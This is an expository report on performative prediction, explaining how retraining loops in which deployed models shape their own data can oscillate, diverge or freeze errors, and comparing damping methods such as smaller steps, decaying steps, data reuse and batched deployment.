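# Damping methods for retraining loops in which a deployed model shapes its own training data

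## How a deployed model comes to train on its own effects

In a retraining loop, an organization deploys a predictive model, collects data that the model has influenced, retrains on those data and deploys the result. Such loops arise wherever people act on predictions, including in navigation, online recommendation, lending, policing and medicine. The loop can oscillate, run away, or settle on a model whose mistakes no longer show up in the new data. Damping is any change to the retraining procedure meant to stop the oscillation or runaway. Researchers have proposed five main forms: smaller or decaying updates, longer waits between deployments, a penalty that keeps each new model near a fixed reference, randomizing which model people encounter, and estimating how the model affects the data before updating it. A damped loop may still produce a model that is wrong, and some forms of damping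 make the model's errors last longer.

When a concert ends and an accident has partly blocked the main road, a navigation service might predict that a smaller road will be faster. If many drivers then take the smaller road, it fills up and the journey takes longer because of the prediction. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, uses this example. A model retrained on that evening's traffic would rate the smaller road as slow and send the next crowd back to the main one. This feedback is called self-defeating because the prediction pushes the outcome away from what was predicted. *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services* (2024) cites documented cases of local congestion linked to routing apps, and adds a simulation that combines GPS records of travel demand with route recommendations from Bing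 Maps, Google Maps, Mapbox and TomTom. In every city simulated, traffic concentrated on fewer roads as more drivers followed the recommendations. These findings are evidence that the model affects the data, which is one half of the loop.

A recommender's predictions are usually self-reinforcing, meaning that they make the predicted outcome more likely. If a model predicts that a visitor will like a video, the platform displays the video prominently, and prominence alone attracts clicks. Those clicks then enter the training data as evidence of liking. *Unbiased Recommender Systems with Implicit Feedback* (2026) describes the long-run result as a "rich-get-richer" effect, in which popular items gain exposure because they are popular. *Building a Scalable, Effective, and Steerable Search and Ranking Platform* (2024) describes a commercial team's attempt to separate the effect of prominence from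 that of liking. The team gave its model each item's position on the page during training and held that input constant when serving customers. In a live A/B test, the use of less popular items rose by 5.7% and engagement did not suffer, which suggests that the model had been treating some clicks caused by prominence as evidence of relevance.

*Related Pins at Pinterest* (2017) describes an example of this loop. Pinterest engineers trained their first ranking model on logs from before any such model existed, then deployed it. When they later trained a model with the same features on newer logs, it could not beat the old one. The engineers hypothesized that the deployed ranker had changed which items appeared in the logs, so the training examples no longer resembled the items a ranker has to sort.

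The direction of the feedback depends on what people do with a prediction, and it can differ even within one hospital. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) contrasts two hospital models. A high predicted risk of readmission can trigger follow-up care that prevents the readmission, whereas a high predicted risk of death can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient then dies as predicted.

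### Two ways to judge a model that moves its own data

The standard vocabulary comes from *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021; first version 2020). They call a prediction performative when it influences the thing it predicts. Their central device is the distribution map, which gives the distribution of data that follows each model's deployment. For a model with parameters θ, that distribution is D(θ). The map has no memory, so deploying the same model twice produces the same distribution, whatever happened in between. It also leaves out changes in the world unrelated to the model. Real environments have both memory and outside change, but leaving them out isolates the model's own influence.

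Loss is a numerical penalty for a wrong prediction, and a model's performative risk is its average loss on the data its deployment produces. The performative optimum is the model with the lowest performative risk. A stable point is a model that would not change if it were retrained on the data its deployment produces.

The two need not coincide, because θ enters the performative risk twice, as the model being scored and as the cause of the data. Ordinary retraining accounts only for the first role. In repeated retraining, known as repeated risk minimization, the developer takes the data produced under the last model as given, fits a new model fully to them, deploys it, and starts again. Stable points are the models that this procedure can leave unchanged.

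### The loop as a single number

In the simplest useful loop, the model is a single number m, its prediction. After deployment, the average outcome is s + b·m, where s is the part that the model does not influence. Under squared loss the best single prediction is the average outcome, so retraining replaces m with s + b·m. The feedback strength b is therefore how far the retrained model moves when the deployed model moves by one unit. Feedback is self-reinforcing when b is positive and self-defeating when b is negative. For example, if raising a travel-time forecast by one minute deters enough drivers to shorten the actual journey by a minute and a half, b is −1.5.

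Perdomo and colleagues used this loop, with s equal to 1, as a counterexample in a proof. Hardt (2026) built a broader theory on the same recursion in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*. In his example, a platform predicts how long visitors will watch each video. Here s reflects the video's quality, and b·m is the extra watch time that results because the platform displays videos with high predictions more prominently. Each video can have its own s and b. Hardt also proved that the recursion still holds when deployment changes how often each kind of video appears, provided that every kind still appears sometimes. A recommender that stops showing certain videos altogether violates this condition, and it then collects no data that could correct its estimates for them.

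A stable point satisfies m = s + b·m, so m = s/(1 − b) when b is not 1. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from that point by b. With s = 1 and a starting model of 0, the first five rounds are as follows.

| Round | b = 0.5 | b = −1.5 | b = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 1.75 | 4.75 |
| 4 | 1.875 | −1.625 | 8.125 |
| 5 | 1.938 | 3.438 | 13.188 |
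| Stable point | 2 | 0.4 | −2 |

With b = 0.5, the gap to the stable point halves each round and the model settles at 2. With b = −1.5, the model jumps back and forth across the stable point at 0.4, landing 1.5 times as far from it each round. With b = 1.5, the stable point is −2, below the start, and the model rises away from it without limit. With b = 1, there is no stable point and the model rises by 1 every round. With b = −1, the model alternates between 0 and 1. The loop therefore converges from every starting point only when b is strictly between −1 and 1.

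Economists debated a version of this problem before machine learning existed. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces it to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast would change the activity it forecast and so invalidate itself. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that some published forecast will still come true if the outcome stays within fixed bounds and varies continuously with the forecast. If the outcome is plotted against the forecast, with both running from 0 to 1, the curve must meet the diagonal, where the two are equal. This argument establishes that a self-consistent forecast exists, but not that retraining will find it. In the column for b = −1.5, such a forecast exists at 0.4, but every round of retraining moves further from it.

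### When repeated retraining converges

Most models have many parameters, and many use losses other than squared error. A 2020 theorem by Perdomo and colleagues extends the one-number condition to a large class of these models, using three quantities.

Sensitivity, written ε, measures how much the data distribution changes when the model changes. A distribution map is ε-sensitive if any two models whose parameters differ by a distance d produce data distributions at most ε·d apart. Perdomo and colleagues measure the gap between distributions with the earth mover's distance. If each distribution is a heap of earth of the same total weight, this is the least average distance the earth must move to reshape one heap into the other.

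Curvature, or strong convexity, is written γ and measures how sharply the average loss rises as the model moves away from its best value. The loss exceeds its minimum by at least γ/2 times the model's squared distance from that best value. Smoothness, written β, limits how fast the gradient, the slope of the loss with respect to the parameters, can change. Here the relevant limit is on the gradient's response to data, which is at most β when an example moves by one unit.

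The theorem states that if ε is less than γ/β, there is exactly one stable point and repeated retraining converges to it from any start. Convergence is geometric, with the distance to the stable point after k rounds at most (εβ/γ)^k times the initial distance. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) combines the three quantities into ρ = εβ/γ, so the condition becomes ρ < 1.

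The proof follows a disturbance once around the loop. Take two deployed models a distance d apart.

1. Their data distributions differ by at most ε·d, by the definition of sensitivity.
2. At any given set of parameters, the average gradient computed on one distribution therefore differs from the gradient computed on the other by at most β·ε·d.
3. The best model for a distribution sits where the average gradient is zero. Because the loss curves upward at a rate of at least γ, a change of β·ε·d in the gradient can shift that spot by at most β·ε·d/γ.

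So two models a distance d apart are at most ρ·d apart after one retraining. When ρ is below 1, such a map is called a contraction, and by Banach's fixed-point theorem it has a single stable point that repeated retraining approaches from any starting model. The deployed model's distance from that point shrinks geometrically, to at most ρ times its previous value each round. Seven rounds are enough to cut the distance a hundredfold if ρ is 0.5, but the bound guarantees this only after 44 rounds if ρ is 0.9.

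For squared loss, γ equals β, so the condition reduces to ε < 1. In the one-number loop, ε is the absolute value of b, so the condition is that b lies between −1 and 1. In a larger model, ρ is an upper limit on the feedback strength and does not indicate whether the feedback reinforces or defeats the prediction. A loop with ρ above 1 may diverge by either route in the table, or it may converge.

If the loss has no curvature, retraining may never settle, even when the deployed model barely affects its data. Perdomo and colleagues show this with the linear loss βyθ, where y is the outcome and the parameter θ lies between −1 and 1. Suppose the outcome equals ε times the deployed model's parameter, where β and ε are positive. Deploying θ = 1 makes the outcome slightly positive, so retraining selects −1. Deploying −1 makes the outcome slightly negative, so retraining selects 1 again. The loop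 swings between the extremes however small ε is, because without curvature a slight change in the data can move the minimizer from one end of its range to the other. They give similar counterexamples for the other assumptions behind the convergence guarantee, so dropping any one of them allows some loops that don't converge.

The theorem covers the worst case, and a given loop can settle without meeting its condition. Perdomo and colleagues simulated a lender using 18,357 records from a public credit-scoring dataset. Simulated applicants changed three of their ten features, such as their number of open credit lines, to look less risky, and the lender retrained a logistic regression on the result. Retraining settled within a few rounds at small values of ε and failed to settle at large ones, although only the smallest value, 0.01, met the theorem's condition. The researchers wrote the formula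 for the applicants' responses, so the test helps show how cautious the theorem is but not how real borrowers behave. The theorem also assumes that each retraining uses the whole distribution. For finite samples, Perdomo and colleagues prove convergence only to a small neighbourhood of the stable point, and they require ε to be below half of γ/β.

The theorem's weak point is its restriction on model influence, which Farina and Perdomo call plainly false in many applications. If a doctor treats every patient above a risk threshold, a tiny change in a patient's score can move them across the threshold and change their outcome by a large amount. No finite ε describes such a jump, and a loop that contains one may have no stable point. When the response is smooth but strong, stable points exist but can be impractical to compute. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026)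 proves that as soon as ρ is slightly above 1, computing one, even approximately, is as hard in the worst case as finding a Nash equilibrium of a general game.

### A stable model that is not the best model

In the one-number loop, the stable point is also the performative optimum, at least if the spread of outcomes around their average does not depend on the model. Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show that the two can differ. A feature X is either +1 or −1. The model predicts that the coin will land heads with probability 1/2 + θX, and the true probability is 1/2 + μX + εθX. The term μX is the bias that the coin has regardless of the forecast, and εθX is the bias that the forecast adds. The loss is squared error.

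With μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.25, retraining replaces θ with 0.2 + 0.25·θ, which is the one-number loop again, with s = 0.2 and b = 0.25. Its stable point is μ/(1 − ε) = 0.267. When X is +1, the stable model forecasts heads with probability 0.767, which matches the true probability. The best model, the performative optimum, is at μ/(1 − 2ε) = 0.4. For the same X, it forecasts 0.9 when the true probability is 0.8, so it over-predicts by 0.1. The case X = −1 is the mirror image.

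The optimum has a lower loss than the stable model because the average squared error is the sum of p(1 − p), the unavoidable uncertainty of a coin with probability p, and the squared gap between p and the forecast. The stable model has no gap, so its loss is 0.767 × 0.233, or 0.179. The optimum's gap adds 0.01, but the coin it induces is more one-sided, with an uncertainty of 0.16, so its total loss is 0.170.

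Retraining would move the model away from the optimum if it started there. The coin lands heads 80% of the time against a forecast of 90%, so a developer refits, lowers θ to 0.3, and expects the loss to fall from 0.170 to 0.160. But deploying the new model weakens the coin's bias, and the loss rises to 0.175. Further rounds raise it to 0.179, even though each refit lowers the loss on the data available at the time.

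Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways to achieve low performative risk. A model can fit current conditions well, which they call learning, or move the data toward a distribution that is easier to fit, which they call steering. The optimum in the coin example owes its advantage to steering, but steering is not always desirable. For example, a lender could improve its predictions by charging applicants whose repayment is uncertain so much interest that they would almost certainly default.

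Stable points are sometimes close to performative optima. Perdomo and colleagues prove that every stable point lies within 2Lε/γ of every performative optimum, where L limits how fast the loss changes as the data change. The two are therefore close when the model has little influence on the data (small ε) and the loss is strongly curved (large γ). But the paper also shows that the performative risk can be concave even where repeated retraining converges, and the stable point can then have the highest performative risk of any available model.

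### Three kinds of frozen error

A frozen error is one that persists because the loop's data no longer reveal it or the loop's updates no longer correct it. It can arise in three ways, which leave different traces in the data.

The loop may settle on a poor model. A developer can easily test for stability by collecting data under the deployed model, retraining, and checking whether anything changes, but this test compares the deployed model with other models only on data that the deployed model produced. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner liken stable points to echo chambers, since the data seen there cannot refute the model. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that certifying an optimum is far harder, because it requires knowing how every other model would perform on the data that it would induce. In the coin example, a developer at 0.267 sees forecasts that exactly match the observed frequencies,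 and no number of further flips under that model would point toward 0.4.

An early error may also fade too slowly. In the one-number loop with b = 0.99, the theorem guarantees convergence, but the distance to the stable point halves only every 69 rounds, or nearly six years of monthly retraining. Keeping old data can slow the correction further. Hardt analyzes language models that train on a mixture of fresh human text and text from earlier models, under the idealization that each model reproduces its training distribution perfectly. If each round trains only on new human text and the latest model's output, and a tenth of the text is fresh, the initial error shrinks by a tenth per round and halves in about seven rounds. If each round instead adds its text to a pool that keeps everything, with the same fresh tenth in each addition, the error after t rounds falls only in proportion to t^(−0.1).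 Halving it takes roughly a thousand times as many rounds as have already passed. If the fresh share of the training data shrinks so quickly that its sum over all future rounds is finite, some of the error never goes away.

The remaining kind comes from a fixed reference model toward which a penalty pulls later models. Hardt analyses the simplest version, in which the reference is zero and the penalty is δ times the squared prediction. Retraining then replaces m with (s + b·m)/(1 + δ), which moves the resting point from s/(1 − b) to s/(1 + δ − b). With s = 1, b = 0.5 and δ = 0.5, the loop settles at 1 instead of the 2 it would reach without the penalty. The reference was too low by 2, and half of that error has passed to every later model. Without feedback the same penalty would pass on only a third, but here each low prediction also lowers the next round's outcomes. Unlike an error at a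 stable point, this one stays visible, because the model keeps predicting 1 while outcomes average 1.5, even after retraining on those outcomes.

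## The case for smaller and decaying updates

Advocates of smaller updates argue that the more a newly deployed model differs from the previous one, the more the data change. They would move the model part of the way toward the new fit, deploy it, observe how people respond, and repeat. This method requires no extra data and no theory of how people react to predictions.

Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues (2020) illustrate the loop in *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* with travel times on one route. Rain lengthens the trip, but each minute that the forecast adds to the usual time deters enough drivers to shorten the trip by ε minutes. They assume ε is below 1, but suppose it is 1.5, the usual trip takes 30 minutes, and rain would add 20 if nobody reacted. A forecast of 50 minutes keeps so many drivers away that the rainy trip takes 20. A model refitted to that day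 forecasts 20, the road fills up, and the next rainy trip takes 65. If the developer moves the forecast only a fifth of the way toward each new trip time, the successive forecasts are 50, 44, 41 and 39.5 minutes. They settle at 38, where the forecast matches the actual trip time.

### Why small steps work in one direction only

Full retraining replaces the prediction m with the average outcome, s + b·m. A damped update moves only a fraction h of the way there, called the step size, so the new prediction is m + h·(s + b·m − m). The stable point m* equals s/(1 − b), so the bracket equals (1 − b)·(m* − m). The observed gap between the average outcome and the prediction is therefore 1 − b times the model's distance from the stable point. Each round closes a share h(1 − b) of that distance, which multiplies the error by 1 − h(1 − b).

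The error shrinks toward zero if this multiplier lies strictly between −1 and 1. When b is below 1, any step size h below 2/(1 − b) meets this condition. For b = −1.5, the limit is 0.8, and a step of 0.4 reaches the stable point in a single round. For b = −9, the limit is 0.2. A small enough step can stabilize self-defeating feedback of any strength, because such feedback exaggerates the observed gap without reversing its sign. At b = −1.5, the observed gap is 2.5 times the true distance, so full retraining overshoots the stable point, which a small enough step avoids.

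When b is above 1, the observed gap has the wrong sign. If the model is above its stable point, outcomes are higher still, so a step of any size toward them moves it further away. At b = 1, the model drifts by h·s each round. Smaller steps slow the divergence. With b = 1.5, full retraining doubles the distance from the stable point in less than two rounds, while a step of 0.1 takes about 14. The delay may give a developer time to notice the problem, but the loop still needs another remedy.

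When a model has many outputs, a single step size has to suit all of them. Suppose one item on a platform has b = −9 and another has b = 0.9. The first converges only if the step is below 0.2, and with a step that small the second item's error takes at least 34 rounds to halve, compared with seven under full retraining. If an item has b above 1, its error keeps growing whatever step size the developer chooses for the others.

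Outputs can also influence one another. *Fixed-Point Reasoners* (Movahedi, Milovanović and colleagues, 2026) gives the rule for this case, describing it as an application of classical results. The paper is about looped transformers, neural networks that apply the same layers to their own output until it stops changing. Near a stable point, one full round approximately multiplies a small error by a matrix, whose eigenvalues take the place of b. If every eigenvalue has a real part below 1, the loop converges from nearby starting points whenever the steps are small enough. Damping does not change the loop's stable points.

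For example, suppose a one-unit rise in the first prediction raises the second outcome by two units, and a one-unit rise in the second prediction lowers the first outcome by two. The eigenvalues are 2i and −2i, with real part zero. Full retraining doubles the error every round and rotates it a quarter turn. A step of 0.2 shrinks the error by about 11% a round, and any step below 0.4 converges.

Movahedi and colleagues adjust the step size as their procedure runs instead of computing it in advance. The procedure tracks how far the next full update would move the output and cuts the step whenever that distance has not improved for a set number of rounds. A retraining team could use the same rule, but in a live system it would have to distinguish oscillation from noise in the data.

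### Farm prices and forecasts learned by regression

Economists worked out this arithmetic for farm markets decades earlier. In the cobweb model, farmers decide how much to plant based on the price they expect, and the harvest then determines the price. If they expect a high price, they plant more and the price falls, so the feedback is self-defeating. Its strength, −b, is the slope of supply divided by the slope of demand. If farmers expect last year's price to return, the market behaves like a model that is repeatedly retrained. Prices then swing more widely each year if supply responds to price more strongly than demand does.

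Marc Nerlove's *Adaptive Expectations and Cobweb Phenomena* (1958) assumes instead that farmers revise the price they expect by a fixed fraction of their last forecasting error. This is the damped update, with h as the fraction. With it, prices can settle in markets where they would swing more and more widely if farmers expected last year's price to repeat.

Later, the economists Margaret Bray and N. E. Savin (1986) and Albert Marcet and Thomas Sargent (1989) studied agents who forecast by rerunning a least-squares regression each period on all the data so far, including data that their own earlier forecasts had influenced. In the simplest case, the regression estimates a single average. The average of t outcomes equals the previous average plus 1/t times the gap between the newest outcome and that average. Refitting on all the data is therefore a damped update with step size 1/t.

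As these steps shrink, the loop behaves more like a continuous process in which m changes at the rate s + b·m − m. In that process, m converges to the stable point exactly when b is below 1. George Evans and Seppo Honkapohja call this condition expectational stability and develop it in *Learning and Expectations in Macroeconomics* (2001). The condition sets no lower limit on b, so the decaying schedule converges even if the strength of the self-defeating feedback is unknown.

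The error can still swing widely in the early rounds. With b = −9, steps of 1/t multiply the error by −9 in the first round, −4 in the second and about −2.3 in the third. It grows to 126 times its original size before it shrinks, and it reaches zero in the tenth round. A schedule that starts with smaller steps, such as 1/(t + 10), avoids these swings.

The running average matters today because many teams retrain on all their stored data. If they weight all rounds equally, they are using decaying steps, whether or not they intended to stabilize the loop.

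### Deploying every gradient step

Most machine-learning models learn by gradient steps, which move the parameters a short distance in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. In the one-number loop, a gradient step on half the squared error is the same as the damped update. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues asked when such steps converge to a stable point if the developer deploys the model after each one.

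The first result assumes that the developer can measure the gradient exactly. When ρ is below 1, a constant step of (γ − εβ)/(2(1 + ε²)β²) brings the model to the stable point at a geometric rate. The earlier analysis by Perdomo and colleagues required ε to be below γ/(γ + β), a narrower range. But full retraining also converges whenever ρ is below 1, so this theorem is no evidence that small steps stabilize any additional loops.

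The prescribed step is also very cautious, at about 0.028 for squared loss with ε = 0.9. With self-reinforcing feedback (b = 0.9), the error takes roughly 830 rounds to fall tenfold, compared with 22 under full retraining. With b = −0.9, it takes 43 rounds. A formula based on ε has to allow for both signs of b.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that when ε exceeds γ/β, which they call a sharp threshold, gradient steps can fail for every sequence of positive step sizes. This is consistent with the finding that small steps stabilize self-defeating feedback of any strength, because the counterexample in their appendix uses self-reinforcing feedback. In it, the outcome z is exactly 1 + εθ, so a higher parameter θ raises the outcome. The loss is −βzθ + (γ/2)θ², so a higher outcome also pushes the parameter up. Each step of size η multiplies the parameter's distance from the stable point by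 1 − η(γ − εβ), which is above 1 for any positive η if εβ exceeds γ.

In the report's terms, b = εβ/γ, which is positive, so this runaway is self-reinforcing. Changing the outcome to 1 − εθ makes the multiplier 1 − η(γ + εβ), so retraining converges for any step size η below 2/(γ + εβ), however large ε is. The threshold is therefore sharp when only the size of the feedback is known, but if the feedback is also known to be self-defeating, a suitable step size allows convergence even with feedback well above the threshold.

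In practice, developers work from samples, and the paper's main result covers the extreme case of one observation per deployment. The developer takes one gradient step after each outcome and deploys the updated model before seeing the next. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that when ρ is below 1, the expected squared distance from the stable point falls in proportion to 1/k after k deployments, which is the usual rate for training on a fixed dataset. Earlier finite-sample guarantees required a number of observations that grew exponentially with the dimension of the data.

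The step size at update k is 1/((γ − εβ)k + c), where the constant c keeps the first steps small. Without feedback, the curvature γ would appear in place of γ − εβ. As the feedback approaches the threshold, γ − εβ shrinks and the later steps must be larger. Achieving the 1/k rate therefore depends on knowing the feedback strength well enough to set the schedule.

Their simulations fit this account. When feedback was weak, deploying after every observation reached the stable point faster than taking several updates between deployments. When feedback was strong, taking several updates was faster. In one test, on the simulated loan applicants of Perdomo and colleagues, they set ε at 100, far above the provable limit. The theoretical schedule no longer applied, so they dropped its dependence on ε and chose a scaling factor by trial and error. A live service could not run dozens of trial loops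 to find such a factor.

Drusvyatskiy and Xiao (2020), in *Stochastic optimization with decision-dependent distributions*, explain why such an ordinary procedure works. Standard training on a fixed dataset collected under the stable model would find that model, but nobody can collect the dataset before finding the model. Data collected under the currently deployed model yield a slightly different gradient. The difference is at most proportional to the current model's distance from the stable one, so it fades as the current model gets closer.

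In the one-number loop, the distortion is exactly b times the remaining distance. At b = 0.5 it cancels half the correction the ideal dataset would give, and at b = 1 it cancels all of it. A negative b enlarges the correction, so the danger there is overshooting.

Drusvyatskiy and Xiao show that, when feedback is sufficiently weak, many standard algorithms converge almost as efficiently as they would on data from the stable model, which can't be obtained in advance. One of them, the proximal point method, keeps updates small by penalizing each new model for its distance from the current one. Unlike a penalty for distance from a fixed reference model, this penalty does not shift the stable point, because it is always measured from the current model.

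### Training on earlier rounds as well

A developer can also damp the loop by fitting each model to a mixture of data from the latest round and earlier ones. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) analyzes the family of methods that combine past datasets with weights summing to one. These methods have the same stable points as repeated retraining.

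Their clearest gain comes from giving equal weight to the last two rounds. They use a variant of the standard framework that measures feedback by how the data respond to a model's predictions rather than its parameters. Retraining on the latest round alone is then guaranteed to converge when a quantity analogous to ρ is below 1. Under a somewhat stronger assumption about how the data respond, the two-round average raises this limit to 2/√3, or about 1.155. They also prove convergence for longer averages, but two rounds gave the best guarantee they could find.

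In the one-number loop, averaging over rounds helps when errors alternate in sign, because they partly cancel. With two rounds in equal parts, the next error is b times the average of the last two, and the loop converges when b is between −2 and 1. A window of n rounds extends the lower limit to −n, and using the full history removes it, as in the economists' regressions. The upper limit stays at 1 in every case, because averaging errors of the same sign doesn't stop the feedback from enlarging them.

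Khorsandi and colleagues also prove a limit on how much reusing past data can help. In the standard framework, they construct a problem, again with self-reinforcing feedback, where every weighting of past data leaves at least a fraction ρ/2 of the error after each round, or 45% when ρ is 0.9. The same limit holds if the developer also penalizes distance from the current model.

One experiment compared training windows of one, two and four rounds, half the history and the full history in a simulated credit market. The simulation was more likely to randomly redraw some features of applicants whom the model rated as likely to default. The measure was how much a model's loss changed when its deployment altered the data. Using two rounds instead of one nearly halved this change in the early rounds, and some advantage remained after 50 rounds. Longer windows added progressively less, while the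 memory and computation they required grew in proportion to their length.

Measuring the change in loss favours slow methods. When successive models barely differ, their data barely differ either, so the loss changes little even if the model is far from its stable point. The experiment is good evidence that reusing data reduces fluctuations in the loop, but weaker evidence that the loop reaches the stable point sooner.

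### How long an early error lasts

Partial steps do not move the stable points, so they cannot fix a loop that settles on a poor model. The coin-forecasting model settles at 0.267 whatever the step size, although 0.4 would give a lower loss. Damping does change how long an early error takes to fade, and under self-reinforcing feedback, decaying steps make it fade slowly.

With steps of 1/t, round t multiplies the error by 1 − (1 − b)/t. The logarithm of this factor is close to −(1 − b)/t, and the sum of 1/t over the rounds so far grows like the logarithm of t. The error therefore falls in proportion to t^(−(1 − b)). At b = 0.9 the exponent is −0.1, so each further tenfold reduction in the error takes ten billion times as many rounds. The table gives the number of rounds, counting from t = 1, that each schedule needs to bring the error below a tenth of its initial size.

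| Feedback strength b | Full retraining (h = 1) | Constant step (h = 0.1) | Decaying step (h = 1/t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | never | 9 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 45 | 32 |
| 0.9 | 22 | 230 | about 5 billion |
| 1.5 | never | never | never |

The same schedule settles a self-defeating loop in three rounds, but in a strongly self-reinforcing loop it leaves an error that lasts longer than any service will exist. Hardt's result for language models that train on a growing pool of text, a tenth of which is fresh, follows the same power law.

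A developer may not notice that the model is still far from its stable point. With s = 1 and b = 0.9, repeated full retraining would bring the prediction to 10. When the model predicts 5, the average outcome is 5.5, so the prediction appears to be off by only 0.5 when it is 5 below the stable point. In round 100, a step of 1/t would raise the prediction by only 0.005. A team that stops retraining once the updates become negligible would stop here, with the model at half its stable value.

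The 1/k guarantee of Mendler-Dünner and colleagues uses a different schedule, so it does not contradict these figures. For squared loss at b = 0.9, their later steps are close to 10/t rather than 1/t. In the one-number loop, steps of 10/(t + 9) start at 1 and cut the error tenfold in 81 rounds. This schedule requires the developer to know b. A developer who believed that b was 0.5 when it was really 0.9 would use steps of 2/(t + 1), and the same reduction would take about 140,000 rounds. Decaying steps eventually converge even if the developer knows nothing about the feedback, but fast convergence requires a quite accurate estimate of it.

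### When the world also changes for other reasons

The calculations so far assume that only the model changes the data. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) also includes outside change. In each round, a share α of the data comes from a distribution that may drift but is unaffected by the model, and the rest responds to the model as before.

The unaffected share α damps the loop by reducing the feedback strength from b to (1 − α)·b. If 40% of the data come from people the model never reaches, a loop with b = 1.5 behaves like one with b = 0.9 and converges. Lee and Zrnic prove the corresponding result for full retraining in general models, where a constant α raises the limit on ε from γ/β to γ/((1 − α)β). But when the outside data drift, the stable point moves too, and a method that has stopped adjusting can't follow it.

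A method can be scored by its regret, the sum over all rounds of its performative risk minus that of the current stable point. With exact gradients and steps that do not decay, regret is at most a constant times the initial distance from the stable point plus the total distance the stable point travels. So if the stable point moves by an amount proportional to 1/√t in round t, the average regret per round goes to zero.

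Lee and Zrnic can guarantee vanishing average regret for steps proportional to 1/t on single observations only if the stable point's movements shrink faster than 1/t. They do not know whether this requirement reflects a real weakness or a loose proof. The methods compared differ in both the schedule and the amount of data per step, so the bounds alone do not establish that the decay causes the weaker guarantee.

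If the stable point of the one-number loop moves by the same amount every round, a model updated with a constant step h ends up trailing it by a fixed distance, equal to 1/(h(1 − b)) rounds of movement. At b = 0.9, this is 10 rounds for full retraining and 100 for a step of 0.1. With steps of 1/t, the distance keeps growing, and at b = 0.9 the model moves only about 9% as far as the stable point. Even without feedback (b = 0), it moves only half as far, because an average over the whole record weights old and new conditions equally.

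Lee and Zrnic's experiments combine data on 30,000 credit-card holders with simulated responses. When the outside part of the data stayed fixed, giving it more weight generally lowered regret. When they redrew it at random each round, more weight raised regret, and at full weight the regret of the single-observation methods grew roughly in proportion to the number of rounds. Independent redraws are a harsh test because one round contains no information about the next, so no schedule could have followed them. The result is therefore weak evidence about the slow drifts that a service usually faces.

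Defenders of small updates can answer the objection about frozen errors by keeping the step size constant, so that retraining never stops correcting the model. With self-defeating feedback, retraining still converges if the step size is below 2/(1 − b). The drawback is that noise persists. In the recursion that Mendler-Dünner and colleagues derive for single observations, each round adds a term equal to the squared step size times the noise in the gradient, and this term goes to zero only if the step size does.

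In the one-number loop, if each observation has standard deviation σ, each round multiplies the model's variance by (1 − h(1 − b))² and then adds h²σ², so the variance settles at hσ²/((1 − b)(2 − h(1 − b))). With b = 0.9 and h = 0.1, the model fluctuates around its stable point with a standard deviation of 0.71σ, compared with 0.23σ if there were no feedback. Reducing h to 0.01 lowers this to 0.22σ, but shrinking an error tenfold then takes about 2,300 rounds instead of 230.

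Larger samples ease this trade-off without slowing the correction. If the service averages 10,000 independent observations per round, the standard deviation at h = 0.1 falls from 0.71σ to 0.007σ, so sampling noise is little reason to let the steps decay.

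## The case for waiting and retraining in batches

A service that averages thousands of observations per update has to keep one model deployed until it has collected them. Advocates of waiting argue that a larger batch makes each update more reliable, and that a longer interval lets people finish reacting to the current model before the developer trains the next one. The two goals can require very different intervals. A busy platform may gather enough data in an hour, while its users may take months to change their habits.

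### Collecting enough data for a reliable update

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues call the batched scheme lazy deployment and contrast it with greedy deployment, which releases a new model after every observation.

1. Deploy the current model and keep a separate working copy.
2. Collect an observation from people who face the deployed model, and take one gradient step on the working copy.
3. Repeat step 2 until the batch is complete.
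4. Deploy the working copy and start the next batch.

The deployed model does not change during a batch, so the steps within a batch are ordinary training on a fixed data distribution. With a large batch, the working copy ends up close to the best fit for that distribution, and lazy deployment approximates repeated retraining. Its prescribed step sizes, unlike those for greedy deployment, do not depend on ε.

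If batches stay the same size, sampling noise keeps the model moving around its stable point. In the one-number loop with b = 0.9 and batches of 100 observations, the prediction keeps fluctuating with a standard deviation of 0.23σ, where σ is the standard deviation of a single observation. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues therefore increase the batch size with each deployment k, in proportion to k^α for any chosen α > 0. They prove that when ρ is below 1, the expected squared distance from the stable point eventually falls roughly in proportion to 1/k^α.

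Lazy deployment needs fewer deployments than greedy deployment but more data, and in the long run a larger α reduces both requirements. To reduce the squared distance a further hundredfold, greedy deployment needs about 100 times as many deployments and observations. Lazy deployment with α = 2 needs about 10 times as many deployments and 1,000 times as many observations. With α = 4, it needs about 3 times as many deployments and 320 times as many observations.

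The bounds also suggest that lazy deployment degrades less than greedy deployment as feedback approaches the threshold. The long-run bound for greedy deployment contains the factor 1/(1 − ρ)², while the bound for lazy deployment contains roughly 1/(1 − ρ²). At ρ = 0.2 these factors are 1.6 and 1.04, so feedback has little effect on either method. At ρ = 0.9 they are 100 and 5.3.

In the simulations described in the previous section, greedy deployment was faster under weak feedback and lazy deployment was faster under strong feedback, which is consistent with these bounds. One set used synthetic data in which the average outcome was 10 plus ε times the prediction. On these data, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues also compared batches growing as k^0.5, k and k², at ε = 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9. The slowest growth gave the fastest early progress, but faster growth did better in the long run. Over 50,000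 observations, these schedules require roughly 1,800, 320 and 50 deployments respectively, compared with 50,000 for greedy deployment.

The provable limit on ε is 0.011 for the simulated loan applicants. Greedy deployment was better at ε = 0.001, but lazy deployment was far better at ε = 100 and improved further when batches grew faster.

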